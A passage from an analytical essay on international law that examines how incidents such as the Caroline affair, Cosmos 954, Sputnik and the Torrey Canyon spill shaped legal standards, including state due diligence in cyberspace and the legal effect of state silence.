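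At that session Switzerland, speaking for 33 states including Canada, proposed "state responsibility and due diligence" as one of five legal topics for structured discussion. According to the automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), South Africa also called for reasonable steps after notification, in nearly the same words as the United States. Israel warned against assuming that rules from physical domains apply in the same way to cyberspace. The British delegate discussed intervention, countermeasures and the use of force but did not mention due diligence. Albania supported applying due diligence to cyberspace.

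In a speech its diplomatic service released as *EU statement UN Global Mechanism ICTs international security*, the European Union listed due diligence among the "fundamental principles and rules of international law". It also said that over 100 states had published legal positions on cyberspace, individually or collectively. That total includes positions on any legal topic, so it does not show that 100 states accept a binding duty of due diligence. The Global Mechanism's thematic groups are due to meet on 7–11 December 2026, according to ThreatCluster's *Launch of Global Mechanism on ICTs for International Security* (2026).

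The Corfu judgment does very well on the reuse test for anchoring, since governments on several continents quote its wording. It does worse on the test of whether rival readings have disappeared. States can repeat "knowingly" without agreeing on what it means, which may partly explain why the word has spread so easily.

### Six hours on rented servers

A hypothetical attack shows why the missing definition matters. At ten in the evening, a criminal group abroad rents servers from a private company in state A and uses them to disable hospital computers in state B. At two in the morning, B's computer emergency team emails its counterpart in A and identifies the servers. The attack ends at four, but nobody in A reads the message until nine. In this example, the harm is serious enough for the rule to apply, and A had nothing to do with the group.

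If the rule requires actual knowledge, A is probably not in breach for failing to stop the attack, because no official knew about it until it was over. If an official had read the email at two, A would have had two hours to act, about as long as Albania had. But Albania only had to warn some ships, while A would have had to reach the company, confirm which customer was responsible and perhaps obtain legal authority to disconnect the servers. A would be in breach if it had made no reasonable effort, but not merely because it failed to finish by four.

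Under constructive knowledge, the unread email counts heavily against A. A state with a national emergency team should probably know what is in its urgent messages, though under the African Union's approach a poor country that cannot afford night staff might have a defence. A could also be at fault for the four hours before the email if the group used well-known malware and B had complained about the same company a month earlier, because A arguably should have noticed sooner. If the malware was new and nobody had complained about the company, there would be little reason to blame A for anything before two o'clock.

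A duty to monitor would make A's position much worse. The argument would begin at ten, and A could be in breach simply because it had no system for detecting such traffic. Countries whose networks only carried the data could face the same claim. Austria, Norway and Costa Rica all accept constructive knowledge but reject a general duty to monitor. Such a duty would require governments to inspect large amounts of private communication, and Austria adds that states may not use due diligence as an excuse to infringe human rights. Their position is difficult because "should have known" already assumes some level of attention. Costa Rica acknowledges this by asking for "a reasonable degree of vigilance", but does not specify the level.

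The minefield is a poor guide to that level. The channel at Saranda was narrow and close to shore, and official look-outs above it had orders to report every movement. The minelayers needed at least two hours, and anyone who saw them at work would have known it was dangerous. The mines were still there three weeks later. In the server attack, the harmful traffic runs through a private company's machines, mixed with a great deal of ordinary traffic. It may look harmless to anyone who sees it, and the group can erase the servers and leave.

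This supports Israel's point that governments have much less control over cyberspace than over a polluting power plant. That point is a good reason not to infer that A knew about the attack just because the servers were in A. But the Court had refused to make that inference even for a guarded strait, so the point is not an argument against the duty itself. Once A has read B's email, it knows about the servers as surely as Albania's commander knew about the approaching warships.

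The Court let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the direct evidence. That reason also fits the server attack less well, because during a cyber attack the victim may know more than the state where the servers are. Afterwards this is partly reversed, because the company's payment records and logs are in A, and A's authorities are best placed to demand them. A less famous point in the 1949 reasoning therefore transfers most easily: a state cannot simply plead ignorance and may have to explain what it did to find out. Austria's own example of a breach is a state that receives a complaint about hackers on its territory and refuses to investigate. In the invented case, A may have a good excuse for what it missed overnight, but a much weaker one if it read the email at nine and did nothing.

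## Two disputes settled by governments: the Caroline and Cosmos 954

The burning of the American steamer *Caroline* in 1837 and the fall of the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 over Canada in 1978 led to disputes that governments argued by diplomatic note and eventually settled without a court ruling. Lawyers still quote a sentence from the Caroline letters when a state claims to have used force in self-defence. Canada received money in the Cosmos settlement, but the settlement did not define "damage", the word on which Canada's claim depended.

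### A raid on the Niagara

In late 1837 rebels against British rule in Canada, many of them Americans, occupied Navy Island, on the Canadian side of the Niagara River. They shelled the Canadian shore, and the *Caroline*, a privately owned 45-ton steamer, brought them men and weapons from Schlosser, New York. On 29 December the local British commander, Colonel McNab, decided to destroy the steamer at the island, but by nightfall it had returned to Schlosser, so his men crossed the river and attacked it there. Besides the crew, 23 Americans who had found no lodging in town were on board. The raiders set the steamer on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls. Green counts one American dead in *Docking the Caroline*, while Kearley counts two in *Raising the Caroline*.

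The American Secretary of State, John Forsyth, demanded redress. Henry Fox, the British minister in Washington, replied that "self-defense and self-preservation" had made the attack necessary. According to Naval Marine Archive's *The case of Alexander McLeod*, the American minister in London presented a formal demand in May 1838, arguing that the British forces had faced no imminent danger. The British Foreign Secretary, Lord Palmerston, took more than three years to answer.

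The quarrel had cooled by the time New York arrested Alexander McLeod, a British subject, in November 1840 and charged him with murder and arson for his alleged part in the raid. Britain protested that the attack was an official act for which no individual could be held responsible. The federal government agreed, but New York's courts rejected the argument and tried him anyway. *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense* (Waxman, 2018) reviews Craig Forcese's history of the affair. In autumn 1841, General Winfield Scott put the risk of war with Britain at 50 per cent, though Forcese thinks this may be much too high. The jury acquitted McLeod.

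Daniel Webster, Forsyth's successor, had answered the British protest on 24 April 1841. He wrote that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that its forces had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. Applying these conditions to the night of the raid, he asked whether warning the people on board would have been useless, and whether the raiders could have waited for daylight or simply seized the vessel. He did not believe that Britain could meet the test.

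In 1842 Britain sent Lord Ashburton to Washington to settle this dispute and several others, including the Canadian border. Webster sent him the 1841 passage again on 27 July. Ashburton replied the next day that they were "perfectly agreed as to the general principles of international law" that applied. He repeated Webster's formula and argued that the facts satisfied it as well as those of any similar case in history. He also expressed regret that Britain had not promptly offered an explanation and apology. The United States then let the matter drop.

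Ashburton's reply made Webster's words usable because in it Britain, the government that had used force, accepted the restrictive standard as its opponent had worded it. If Ashburton had defended the raid under a looser right of self-preservation, the letters would have contained two rival standards, and later governments could have quoted whichever they preferred. Britain could accept Webster's standard because doing so admitted nothing about the raid. The two men never agreed on whether the raid had been lawful, so they left no agreed example of what satisfies the standard.

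### From Webster's papers to Nuremberg

The formula also had to reach people outside the dispute. Some of the McLeod correspondence was public before Webster wrote his letter. According to Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament, the Foreign Secretary was willing in February 1841 to give Parliament only what Congress had already received and American newspapers had printed. An 1848 collection of Webster's official papers made his letters easy to find. Kearley identifies this collection as the main source for the first commentators, including Henry Halleck, who quoted the formula in an 1861 treatise.

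For about a century, these writers tied the sentence to the facts of the case and discussed it as part of the question of when one state could send forces into another's territory in peacetime. American writers usually placed it under the rights of neutral states, and British writers under self-preservation. In *The Caroline and McLeod Cases* (1938), Jennings wrote that the affair had changed self-defence "from a political excuse to a legal doctrine" and called it the *locus classicus*, or standard authority, on self-defence. His article was about intervention abroad, but the phrase *locus classicus* was easy to quote without that context.

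After the Second World War, the Nuremberg tribunal applied Webster's test to Germany's invasion of Norway. The defence argued that Germany had attacked to forestall an Allied landing. The judges took the test from a 1906 American digest of international law and rejected the argument. This is strong evidence of anchoring. The use was still fairly faithful to the original, because the German army had crossed a border.

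Later writers dropped that limit. According to Kearley, the first treatises to apply the formula to self-defence in general appeared in the 1960s. By 1992 a standard English treatise co-edited by Jennings presented the Caroline incident as the source of the basic elements of the right of self-defence.

The Caroline letters are now used to interpret the UN Charter. Article 2(4) prohibits the use of force, while Article 51 preserves an "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On one reading, a state may respond only once an attack has begun (whether a cyber operation can amount to one is also disputed). On another, "inherent" means that states kept the customary right they had before 1945, including anticipatory self-defence, which is force against an attack that is about to happen. Supporters of this second reading often use Webster's formula to define that right, although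 he wrote it to show how little Britain was allowed to do.

### Does the formula fit modern self-defence?

The letters predate the ban on force. In Webster's time a state could go to war for almost any reason, so it needed a plea of self-defence mainly to excuse violence in peacetime. In 2001 the International Law Commission concluded that the incident "really involved the plea of necessity", at a time when the law on force had a quite different basis. Green adds that Britain's bombardment of Copenhagen in 1807 would probably have failed Webster's test, as would American incursions into Spanish territory in 1817. Green also cites a case from long after the letters, in 1923, when Italy bombed and occupied Corfu in response to an assassination. The council of ambassadors that handled the dispute held the occupation lawful without considering whether it was proportionate.

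These examples are good evidence that two diplomats did not create a custom in 1842. They matter less to the formula's present authority, which depends mostly on how judges, governments and scholars have used it since 1945. Green concludes that the formula does not represent today's customary law but remains a useful tool for understanding it.

The raid was also aimed at an armed group, the private rebels whom the *Caroline* served. Washington had tried, without much success, to stop its citizens from helping them. Kearley argues that Webster's conditions were so strict because Britain had violated the territory of a state that had done it no legal wrong. Those conditions make little sense for a country repelling an invasion. If foreign troops occupied an empty stretch of its land, the country might struggle to show an "overwhelming" necessity, and the "no choice of means" condition could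 oblige it to negotiate before using force.

The same facts, however, make the case more relevant to strikes on terrorist groups abroad. In 1838 Sir George Arthur wrote to London about the border and described the American authorities as "either unable or unwilling" to prevent aggression against Canada. Governments now use almost the same words to justify attacking armed groups in states that do not control them.

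Forcese points out that the rebels had held Canadian territory and fired on the mainland for weeks before the raid, so McNab was trying to weaken an attack already in progress. He finds it "astonishing" that lawyers turned the Caroline into the leading case on anticipating an attack, and Waxman admits to having made the same mistake.

Since 2002 the main argument has been over "imminent", the usual modern shorthand for Webster's test. In its National Security Strategy that year, the Bush administration argued that states had to adapt the idea of an imminent threat to the capabilities and aims of new adversaries. In 2016 Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, said that an attack could be imminent even if the defending state had no specific evidence of where it would happen or what form it would take. Governments can also use the word with very little explanation. Oakley (2020),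 discussing Webster's letter, recalls the briefing on Iran that the Trump administration gave Congress in January 2020, which two Republican lawmakers criticised as "insulting and demeaning".

The Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* takes the more radical approach of making necessity the governing test, with imminence only one part of it. It focuses on cases where a state is making itself immune to any later attack, so waiting would remove the option of acting.

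This argument has some basis in the letters, because Webster's sentence requires a "necessity" and does not contain the word "imminent". But he also required "no moment for deliberation", and a government that has studied a threat for years and chosen a convenient date to strike has had plenty of time to deliberate. Forcese and Waxman are probably right that the formula need not be a rigid rule, but reading it this loosely removes most of what Ashburton agreed to.

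### A satellite, a search and a bill

Cosmos 954 went into orbit on 18 September 1977 with a nuclear reactor on board. On 24 January 1978 it re-entered the atmosphere and broke up over Canada, dropping debris on the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. According to Canada's statement of claim, reproduced in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), the Soviet Union had given Canada no warning. On the day of the re-entry, the Soviet ambassador predicted at most "insignificant local pollution" and offered to send specialists. Canadian officials wanted information about the reactor instead, and received some in March and May.

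With American help, Canadian teams searched for debris and removed it until mid-October. All but two of the pieces they recovered were radioactive, some lethally so. The operation cost Canada nearly C$14 million, but Canada claimed only C$6,041,174.70. *After the Fall* explains that the claim covered the extra costs of the search and left out what Canada would have spent on the same staff and equipment anyway. Canada also left out American costs of about three million dollars.

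Canada relied mainly on the 1972 Space Liability Convention. Article II makes a launching state absolutely liable for damage that its space object causes on the ground, which means that the victim need not prove fault. What the Soviet government knew therefore hardly mattered, although the other government's knowledge had been the main question in the Corfu Channel case. Moscow had also admitted that the debris was its own. The difficult question was whether the satellite had caused "damage", which the Convention defines as loss of life, injury or other harm to health, or loss of or damage to property.

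Canada added a claim under general principles of international law, arguing that the crash violated its sovereignty whether or not it did any harm. It did not object to the satellite's passing overhead in orbit, which states had come to accept. *After the Fall* considers the sovereignty claim extremely weak. During the drafting of the Convention, the Soviet delegate had said that it should not allow token compensation for a mere intrusion, and the Americans had agreed. In its reply of May 1979, Moscow pointed to treaty provisions on returning astronauts and space objects that land in other countries. Those provisions suggest that states were prepared to tolerate accidental landings, but they do not establish who should pay when debris from a reactor falls on another country.

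### Is a search "damage"?

Nearly all the money Canada claimed was for finding and removing debris, and none was for death or injury. The definition of damage is written as a complete list and does not mention search or clean-up costs. Much of the land the teams searched also contained nothing dangerous. On a strict reading, the Soviet Union might have owed something for the contaminated spots but little or nothing for the search that found them.

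Canada answered that radioactive debris had made part of its territory unfit for use, and that this was damage to property. If so, Canada had a duty to limit the harm and could recover the reasonable cost of doing so. Article XII supports this, because it requires compensation that restores the victim to the condition it would have been in "if the damage had not occurred".

The hardest step is justifying compensation for searching land that turned out to be clean, which *After the Fall* defends with a hypothetical case. An army practising with landmines strays across a border and cannot remember where it laid them, or how many. The neighbouring state sweeps the whole area and finds only a few. The paper argues that this state should recover the full cost of the sweep, even if it had found no mines, because nobody could safely use any of the land until the sweep was over.

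This argument is persuasive when the victim has sound reasons for its fear, as Canada did. But it makes the extent of the damage depend partly on what the victim knows, so a state could reduce its bill by giving prompt and accurate information. That would have been a sensible incentive in January 1978, when Canada was asking about the reactor. The argument also needs some limit on excessive searches, and Canada supplied one by claiming only costs that were reasonable, directly caused by the crash and calculable with reasonable certainty.

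The settlement of 2 April 1981 resolved none of this. Its operative articles require the Soviet Union to pay C$3 million and Canada to accept it in "full and final settlement of all matters connected with the disintegration" of the satellite. They do not mention the Convention, liability or damage. The sum is just under half of the claim and does not match either of the two phases into which Canada had divided its costs. The text does not show whether Moscow accepted that search costs were recoverable but thought these too high, or denied that it owed anything and paid to end the dispute.

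### Why only one settlement left a formula

The Cosmos settlement established no rule on search costs because the Soviet Union never answered Canada's standard as Ashburton had answered Webster's. Canada's test, which required costs to be reasonable, directly caused and calculable, was at least as clear as Webster's. It was also published. *International Legal Materials*, an American journal of legal documents, printed Canada's claim in 1979 and the settlement two years later as *Protocol on Settlement of Canada's Claim for Damages Caused by "Cosmos 954"* (1981). If the Soviet Union had agreed that a state may recover reasonable search costs, but argued that Canada's were excessive, it could have paid the same three million dollars and established a rule.

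The Soviet Union had an obvious reason not to concede that search costs counted as damage, since doing so might have been expensive the next time a satellite fell. Britain, by contrast, could accept Webster's standard without paying anything. Canada got its money without the risk of losing the argument about damage. The Convention lets a claimant ask for a claims commission if negotiations fail for a year, and a commission would have had to deal with the definition of damage, but the two governments settled without one. Settling without an admission suits both parties, which is one reason diplomacy so often ends incidents without clarifying the law.

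An incident may not fix a rule's meaning even if it produces a clear standard that the other side accepts and that is published. Forcese considers the Caroline affair "remembered by chance, and not design". If Forsyth and Fox had settled it in 1838, Webster would not have written his letter. Later governments also kept using the formula because states often claim self-defence.

Claims for fallen satellites are much rarer. By 1979 people had recovered pieces of foreign rockets and satellites in at least 45 cases, according to a newspaper report quoted in *After the Fall*, and the only known casualty was a Cuban cow. When the American space station Skylab scattered debris over Australia that July, an American official promised to pay for any damage, but nobody reported any. LegaCarta's *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* lists Cosmos 954 as the only application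 of the Convention's liability rules up to 2005. Orbital Radar's *Liability Convention*, an undated glossary entry, also lists it as the only claim. Cosmos 954 is probably still the only one, although neither source is an official register.

In December 1992 the UN General Assembly filled some of the gaps by adopting principles on the use of nuclear power sources in space. They call for safety assessments before launch and for warnings when a reactor may fall to Earth. They also provide that compensation should include the proven costs of search, recovery and clean-up, including help from other countries. That covers both Canada's claim and the American costs it had left out. But the principles are not binding and apply only to nuclear power sources. A state that had to search its territory for a tank of toxic rocket fuel would still have to argue, as Canada did, that the search was part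 of the damage.

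## Sputnik and the legal effect of silence

Canada had not objected to Cosmos 954 passing overhead in orbit, but in 1957 no rule clearly permitted such flights, and the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation seemed to forbid them. The Convention recognizes every state's "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the airspace above its territory and requires foreign military aircraft to get permission to enter. But it does not say how high airspace extends. If airspace has no upper limit, a satellite needs the consent of every country beneath its orbit.

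Lawyers had noticed the problem before anything was in orbit. *Artificial Satellites*, a 1957 article in the *American Journal of International Law*, argued that governments did not have outer space in mind when they made their air agreements. It cited Wilfred Jenks, who thought that projecting a country's territory into space made no astronomical sense, and suggested the freedom of the seas as the closest analogy.

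### An American plan and a Soviet satellite

The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik on 4 October 1957 without asking anyone's permission. According to NASA, it had already crossed the United States twice, unnoticed, when Radio Moscow announced the launch. American scientists estimated that it orbited about 200 to 500 miles above the Earth. Within days it had passed over nearly every country, and none had protested.

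Washington had hoped for this reaction, though to an American satellite. President Eisenhower wanted to watch Soviet bases from above to guard against a surprise attack. *The Origins of U.S. Space Policy* (Hall, 1992) describes a 1955 report by a panel under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The panel recommended launching a small scientific satellite to establish "freedom of space" in international law for the military satellites that would follow.

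The president's senior advisers on defence and foreign policy took up the idea that May. Their draft policy, NSC 5520, is in the National Security Council's declassified file *Implications of the Soviet Earth Satellite for U. S. Security* (1957). The draft recommended launching the satellite under the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme for 1957–58, to emphasise its peaceful purposes. It also required that the arrangements not imply that the United States needed prior consent from any country the satellite might cross. Asking permission, even as a courtesy, could have conceded that consent was needed. The draft also gave scientific and prestige reasons for the launch, and historians still disagree about how much overflight mattered in the decision.

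According to American Spacecraft's *One Small Ball in the Air*, Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, told Eisenhower on 8 October 1957 that the Soviets had unintentionally done the United States "a good turn". Two days later, according to National Security Council minutes (1957), he called the Soviets "very helpful" because their satellite had so far crossed practically every nation without protest. In one respect Sputnik served American purposes better than an American satellite would have, because the government most likely to object to American satellites had now launched its own without asking anyone.

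### From silence to a treaty

Koroma (2011), then a judge of the International Court of Justice, recalls that the two superpowers first discussed whether to regulate space by analogy with air law. The discussion soon moved to the UN. In 1959 a temporary UN committee reported that, since the Geophysical Year, countries had acted on the premise that satellites could fly over any territory. The committee thought this practice might have begun to establish a rule that outer space was free for all to explore and use. The Soviet Union had boycotted the committee but soon voted for much the same rule.

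On 20 December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted resolution 1721, which commended two principles to states "for their guidance". The first was that international law applies in outer space. The second was that outer space is free for all states to explore and use and is not subject to national appropriation. In December 1963 the Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration that repeated these principles and added others. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty then made the main principles binding on the states that joined it.

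These texts protect overflight indirectly. None expressly mentions it, but a state that cannot own any part of outer space has no basis for closing the part above its territory.

States disagreed more about what satellites could do while overhead. In 1962 the Soviet Union proposed that the UN declare it unlawful to gather intelligence by satellite. It dropped the demand the following year, after it had begun to fly its own spy satellites. The lack of protest in 1957 had therefore not settled whether satellites could be used for spying, which was the use that mattered most to Washington.

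### Did custom form instantly?

Lawyers were used to customs that took generations to form. In a 1965 article, Bin Cheng, a professor in London, asked whether the UN resolutions on space had created "instant" custom. He thought that custom had only one essential element, *opinio juris*, and that repeated practice was merely evidence of it. A rule could therefore exist as soon as states clearly agreed that it was law, and a General Assembly resolution could be evidence of that agreement. But Cheng concluded that the space resolutions did not bind UN members. Their wording supports his conclusion, since both only offered states guidance.

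Manfred Lachs, a Polish judge who had chaired the UN's legal subcommittee on space, relied on what states had done. In 1969 the ICJ had to decide whether a method of dividing the seabed, set out in a 1958 treaty, had become custom. Lachs thought it had, and in a dissenting opinion he used the first satellites to show how quickly custom can form. He argued that the launching states had sought no permission, other states had not protested, and freedom of movement in outer space had become law within a remarkably short time. The majority accepted that a short period did not necessarily prevent custom from forming, but it required practice that was "both extensive and virtually uniform" and found no such practice in the seabed case.

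The International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on custom do not require a practice to last for any particular time, and the commentary cites space law as a field where custom has sometimes developed rapidly. But the Commission insists that some time must pass and that "instant custom" does not exist. A resolution cannot create custom by itself, though it may be evidence of a rule or help one develop.

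The written texts matter more than Lachs's brief account suggests. A sceptic could argue that states made the rule by voting for the 1961 and 1963 resolutions and joining the treaty, and that their earlier silence meant only that a small radio transmitter bothered nobody. But the treaty came almost ten years after Sputnik and binds only its parties. The resolutions cannot easily explain why the rule applied before the treaty or to states outside it, since *The Crystallisation of General Assembly Space Declarations into Customary International Law* (Lee and Freeland, 2003) describes the legal effect of such texts as still somewhat controversial.

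The 1959 report is better evidence for Lachs's view, because in it a UN committee treated unopposed flights as the possible beginning of a rule. The silence probably helped prevent the rival rule that every satellite needed permission, and the later texts set out the rule that took its place. This fits the Commission's account of how a treaty can crystallise a custom that has started to emerge.

### When does silence count?

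Silence has no legal meaning by default. Under the Commission's Conclusion 10(3), failure to react over time "may serve as evidence" that states accept a practice as law. This holds only if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. The conditions are there to exclude silence that has nothing to do with the law. Azaria (2024), in *State Silence as Acceptance*, reviews the cases that give them content, which can be turned into a checklist:

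1. Knowledge: the state knew of the practice, or must have known because it was so public. In 1951 the ICJ held that Britain, as a North Sea power, could not have been unaware of a Norwegian decree of 1869 on coastal waters.
2. Capacity: the state was able to respond. In 2021 the Court took into account the civil war that had deprived Somalia of a fully working government between 1991 and 2005. Technical weakness is a poorer excuse. Siam had relied on French officers to map its border with Cambodia, and it lost the temple of Preah Vihear after failing to object to their map.
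3. Interest: the practice affected the silent state's rights or interests. Azaria adds that the other side must have made a definite and consistent legal claim, by words or conduct, since otherwise nobody can tell what the silent state is accepting.
4. Time: the state had a reasonable period in which to object. The Court considered almost five years too short in a dispute over Canadian exploration permits in the Gulf of Maine, but in Azaria's reading two years could be enough for Siam's border.

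Azaria describes acquiescence as a presumption. States that stay silent under these conditions probably accept the claim, and the law tolerates some mistakes for the sake of stability. In *State silence in international law*, a speech to European government lawyers, Azaria (2026) explained that the factors must be weighed together, so the clearer and more widespread a claim is, the less time other states have to object.

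The speech also reported the early results of an anonymous survey of government legal advisers about their non-legal reasons for silence. Between them, respondents had experienced all eleven reasons listed. No one from the Asian and Pacific group had answered, so the survey is far from representative, but it supports the case for strict conditions. International courts have rarely accepted such reasons when states offered them afterwards. This is hard on small states, which have fewer lawyers to follow what others are doing and may have more to lose by complaining.

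### Sputnik and the U-2

Sputnik met the knowledge test once Moscow announced it, although governments knew less about what it was doing. The CIA director could not tell Eisenhower's advisers whether it was sending coded messages, and Eisenhower asked about a rumour that it was taking photographs. Any independent state could have protested by diplomatic note, but much of Africa was still under colonial rule. Quarles relied on the absence of protests after only six days, which proves almost nothing. By the end of 1961, states had watched satellites pass overhead for four years, and on Azaria's approach that could be long enough for a practice so public and consistent.

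The argument from silence is weakest on whether states had an interest to protect, because it is circular. A state needed to protest only if Sputnik infringed its rights, and nobody had settled whether sovereignty extended that high. It was also unclear what the Soviet Union was claiming. A Soviet lawyer, G. P. Zadorozhny, argued that other countries turned beneath the satellite, so it did not fly over them. Lai explains that American officials had counted on an innocuous scientific satellite to open the way for reconnaissance satellites. But a government that let a research satellite pass had not clearly accepted a spy satellite. The silence is reasonable evidence that states did not think Sputnik needed permission, but poor evidence that they accepted any broader rule.

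States reacted very differently when they thought a foreign craft was in their airspace. The American U-2 spy plane flew about 13 miles up, which for years kept it out of reach of Soviet air defences. On 1 May 1960 a missile brought one down near Sverdlovsk. The Soviet Union protested, took the matter to the UN Security Council and tried the pilot, Francis Gary Powers. The Council declined to condemn the United States. The US government defended the flights as a precaution against surprise attack, but it claimed no legal right to make them and did not protest against the downing of the plane.

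Two months later a Soviet fighter shot down an American RB-47 reconnaissance aircraft over the Barents Sea, and the United States protested, insisting that the aircraft had been over international waters. It had not protested the loss of the U-2, although it knew what had happened, had an obvious interest and, as the RB-47 case showed, would object when it thought the law was on its side. Its silence almost certainly meant that it accepted Soviet sovereignty up to an altitude of 13 miles.

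The earlier flights are a warning against reading silence too quickly. Moscow protested about the first ones in July 1956 but let several later flights pass without public complaint, including one on 9 April 1960. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Why Silence Isn't Always Golden* argues that a state that is the victim of espionage would be expected to protest, and that its silence can therefore count as acceptance. Applied mechanically here, that gives the wrong answer. Soviet radar had tracked the aircraft, but a protest would have advertised that the air defences could not stop it. Azaria's requirement of a legal claim deals with the case better. Washington kept the flights secret and asserted no right to make them, so there was nothing for Moscow to accept. (Covert cyber operations raise the same difficulty.)

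### The Bogotá Declaration

On 3 December 1976 seven equatorial states (Colombia, Congo, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya, Uganda and Zaire) challenged part of the freedom that had followed Sputnik. A satellite in geostationary orbit, about 22,000 miles above the equator, stays over one spot on the Earth, which makes the orbit valuable for communications. In JAXA's *Declaration of the First Meeting of Equatorial Countries* (1976), the seven claimed the parts of this orbit above their territory as a natural resource. At a radio conference in early 1977, according to the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, equatorial states demanded prior authorisation for satellites placed there. They claimed no other orbits, so they did not challenge the passage of satellites like Sputnik.

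The first geostationary satellite went up in 1964, so these states may have waited too long. The satellites were public knowledge, and by the claimants' own account they affected national resources. Twelve years is a long time by the standards of the Court's cases. The claimants' best excuse is that they lacked the capacity to respond sooner. Four of the seven were under colonial rule when Sputnik flew, and Kenya joined the UN three days after the General Assembly adopted its 1963 declaration. The Bogotá text adds that developing countries had lacked the scientific advice to see the consequences of proposals that industrialised powers had drafted for their own benefit.

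That is a serious complaint about how the law was made, but Siam's experience suggests that a court would give it limited weight. Ecuador and Uganda had a further problem because they had already joined the 1967 treaty, which bans appropriation.

Other states objected to the new claim. When Colombia raised the matter again in 2015 at a conference of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio frequencies and satellite orbits, 17 states replied in an ITU declaration that such claims "cannot be recognized". These exchanges stop either side from later presenting the other's silence as consent. Satellite operators have continued to use the orbit without the equatorial states' permission.

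### Where airspace ends

The Bogotá states identified a real gap in the 1967 treaty, which bans the appropriation of outer space but does not say where outer space begins. They argued that the ban therefore could not cover the geostationary orbit, but this is hard to accept for an orbit 22,000 miles up. The omission matters much more at lower altitudes. The U-2 affair is good evidence that 13 miles is within national airspace, and the reaction to Sputnik suggests that 200 miles is not. Neither incident produced a boundary between those heights, and some later satellites came within 100 miles of the Earth.

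Many people use 100 kilometres, or about 62 miles, as a convenient boundary between airspace and outer space. No global treaty adopts it, and the United States has long argued that states do not need a defined boundary. That position is consistent with the US Air Force's early push for an ad hoc approach to space law, which Terrill describes. Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, sees little prospect of new rules through treaties or custom, because treaty-making has stalled and custom has not produced a coherent set of binding norms.

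A spaceplane returning home might fly over a neighbouring country at a height of 50 miles. It would need the neighbour's permission if that height counts as airspace, but not if it counts as outer space. The neighbour might stay silent either because it agrees that the craft is in space or because it sees no harm in one flight, and the 1957 precedent would not establish which.

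## The Torrey Canyon and why some disasters produce treaties

After the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall in March 1967, states adopted two treaties on oil pollution in less than three years. By comparison, they took almost ten years after Sputnik to put the freedom of outer space into a treaty. One of the oil treaties sets out when a coastal state may act against a foreign ship on the high seas, and the other sets out who pays when oil is spilled. Both closely fit the case of a laden crude-oil tanker, and the compensation rules took decades to reach other ships and cargoes. Some deadlier disasters led to no comparable treaty.

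### Ten days on the reef

The *Torrey Canyon* belonged to a Bermudian company, flew the Liberian flag, had an Italian crew and was on charter to British Petroleum. According to *International Maritime Conventions Volume III*, it was carrying 119,328 tons of crude oil to Milford Haven in Wales. *Ships that Changed the Law* (Rares, 2017) explains that the master had to catch the high tide on the evening of 18 March or wait about a week for another one high enough. Overnight, currents pushed the ship off course and close to the Seven Stones, a reef between Land's End and the Scilly Isles. When the master ordered a hard turn, the ship did not respond, probably because it was still on autopilot.

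About 30,000 tons of oil escaped almost immediately. The navy sprayed the slick with highly toxic detergents while a Dutch firm tried to refloat the ship. On 21 March an explosion killed the head of the salvage team. The ship broke in two on Easter Sunday, and two days later British aircraft began bombing it to burn the remaining oil. They dropped petrol, napalm and about 28 tonnes of bombs, a quarter of which missed. Oil eventually polluted 120 miles of the Cornish coast and 50 miles of Normandy.

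In a debate on 10 April (Hansard, 1967), the Home Secretary, Roy Jenkins, gave technical reasons why the government had waited ten days before bombing the ship. The navy's chief salvage officer had advised trying to refloat it, and bombing might have released the oil without burning it. Keith Joseph, for the Opposition, suspected that ministers had felt "totally shackled by law and finance". He pointed out that the navy minister had twice said that nothing could be done without the owners' agreement, while the Prime Minister now claimed to be indifferent to international law. Jenkins dismissed Joseph's argument as rubbish.

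Jenkins's reasons are persuasive, but the law really was unclear. Britain claimed only three miles of territorial sea, and on the high seas a ship is normally subject only to the state whose flag it flies. The Spectator (1967) called the accident "a jurist's dream" and asked whether the rock was within English jurisdiction at all. One Labour member thought bombing a wreck was lawful enough but bombing a ship was a different matter. The International Law Commission later cited the bombing as an example of necessity. No other state protested, but their silence gave little guidance on how bad a spill would have to be to justify bombing another ship.

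### Finding someone to sue

The British government issued a writ in London on 4 May 1967. It could not seize the *Torrey Canyon*, which had sunk, and the owners could keep their two other tankers away from British ports. In July one of these, the *Lake Palourde*, entered Singapore harbour to pick up two coils of wire rope. Within minutes a British government lawyer and a court bailiff had boarded it and fixed a warrant to the mainmast. The ship left five days later, after its insurer had provided a bond for $8.4 million. French officials chased it in a launch but had to give up at the three-mile limit. France arrested the ship in Rotterdam a year later.

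The governments also needed a legal basis for their claims. English law required proof of fault, and in the 1950s this requirement had defeated a claim by the town of Southport, whose foreshore was fouled when the master of a small tanker discharged 400 tons of oil to save his ship and crew. Fault was easier to show in the *Torrey Canyon* case because the master had made obvious mistakes, although it was unclear whether the crew worked for the owners or the charterers. In another defence, the owners' lawyers told a colonel who leased one of the polluted islands that British bombs had released most of the oil.

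Even if the British and French governments had won their whole case, the owners could have limited their liability in England to about £1.75 million, roughly a quarter of what the governments wanted. The governments settled for £3 million in November 1969, while delegates in Brussels were negotiating the new rules.

### "Grave and imminent danger"

Britain had called an extraordinary council meeting of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization (IMCO) for 4 and 5 May 1967, according to a written answer in Hansard (1967). IMCO was the UN's shipping agency, now called the International Maritime Organization (IMO). It set up a legal committee that year, and in November 1968 its Assembly adopted the resolution *Convening of a Conference on "Torrey Canyon" Matters* (IMO, 1968). The conference adopted both treaties on 29 November 1969.

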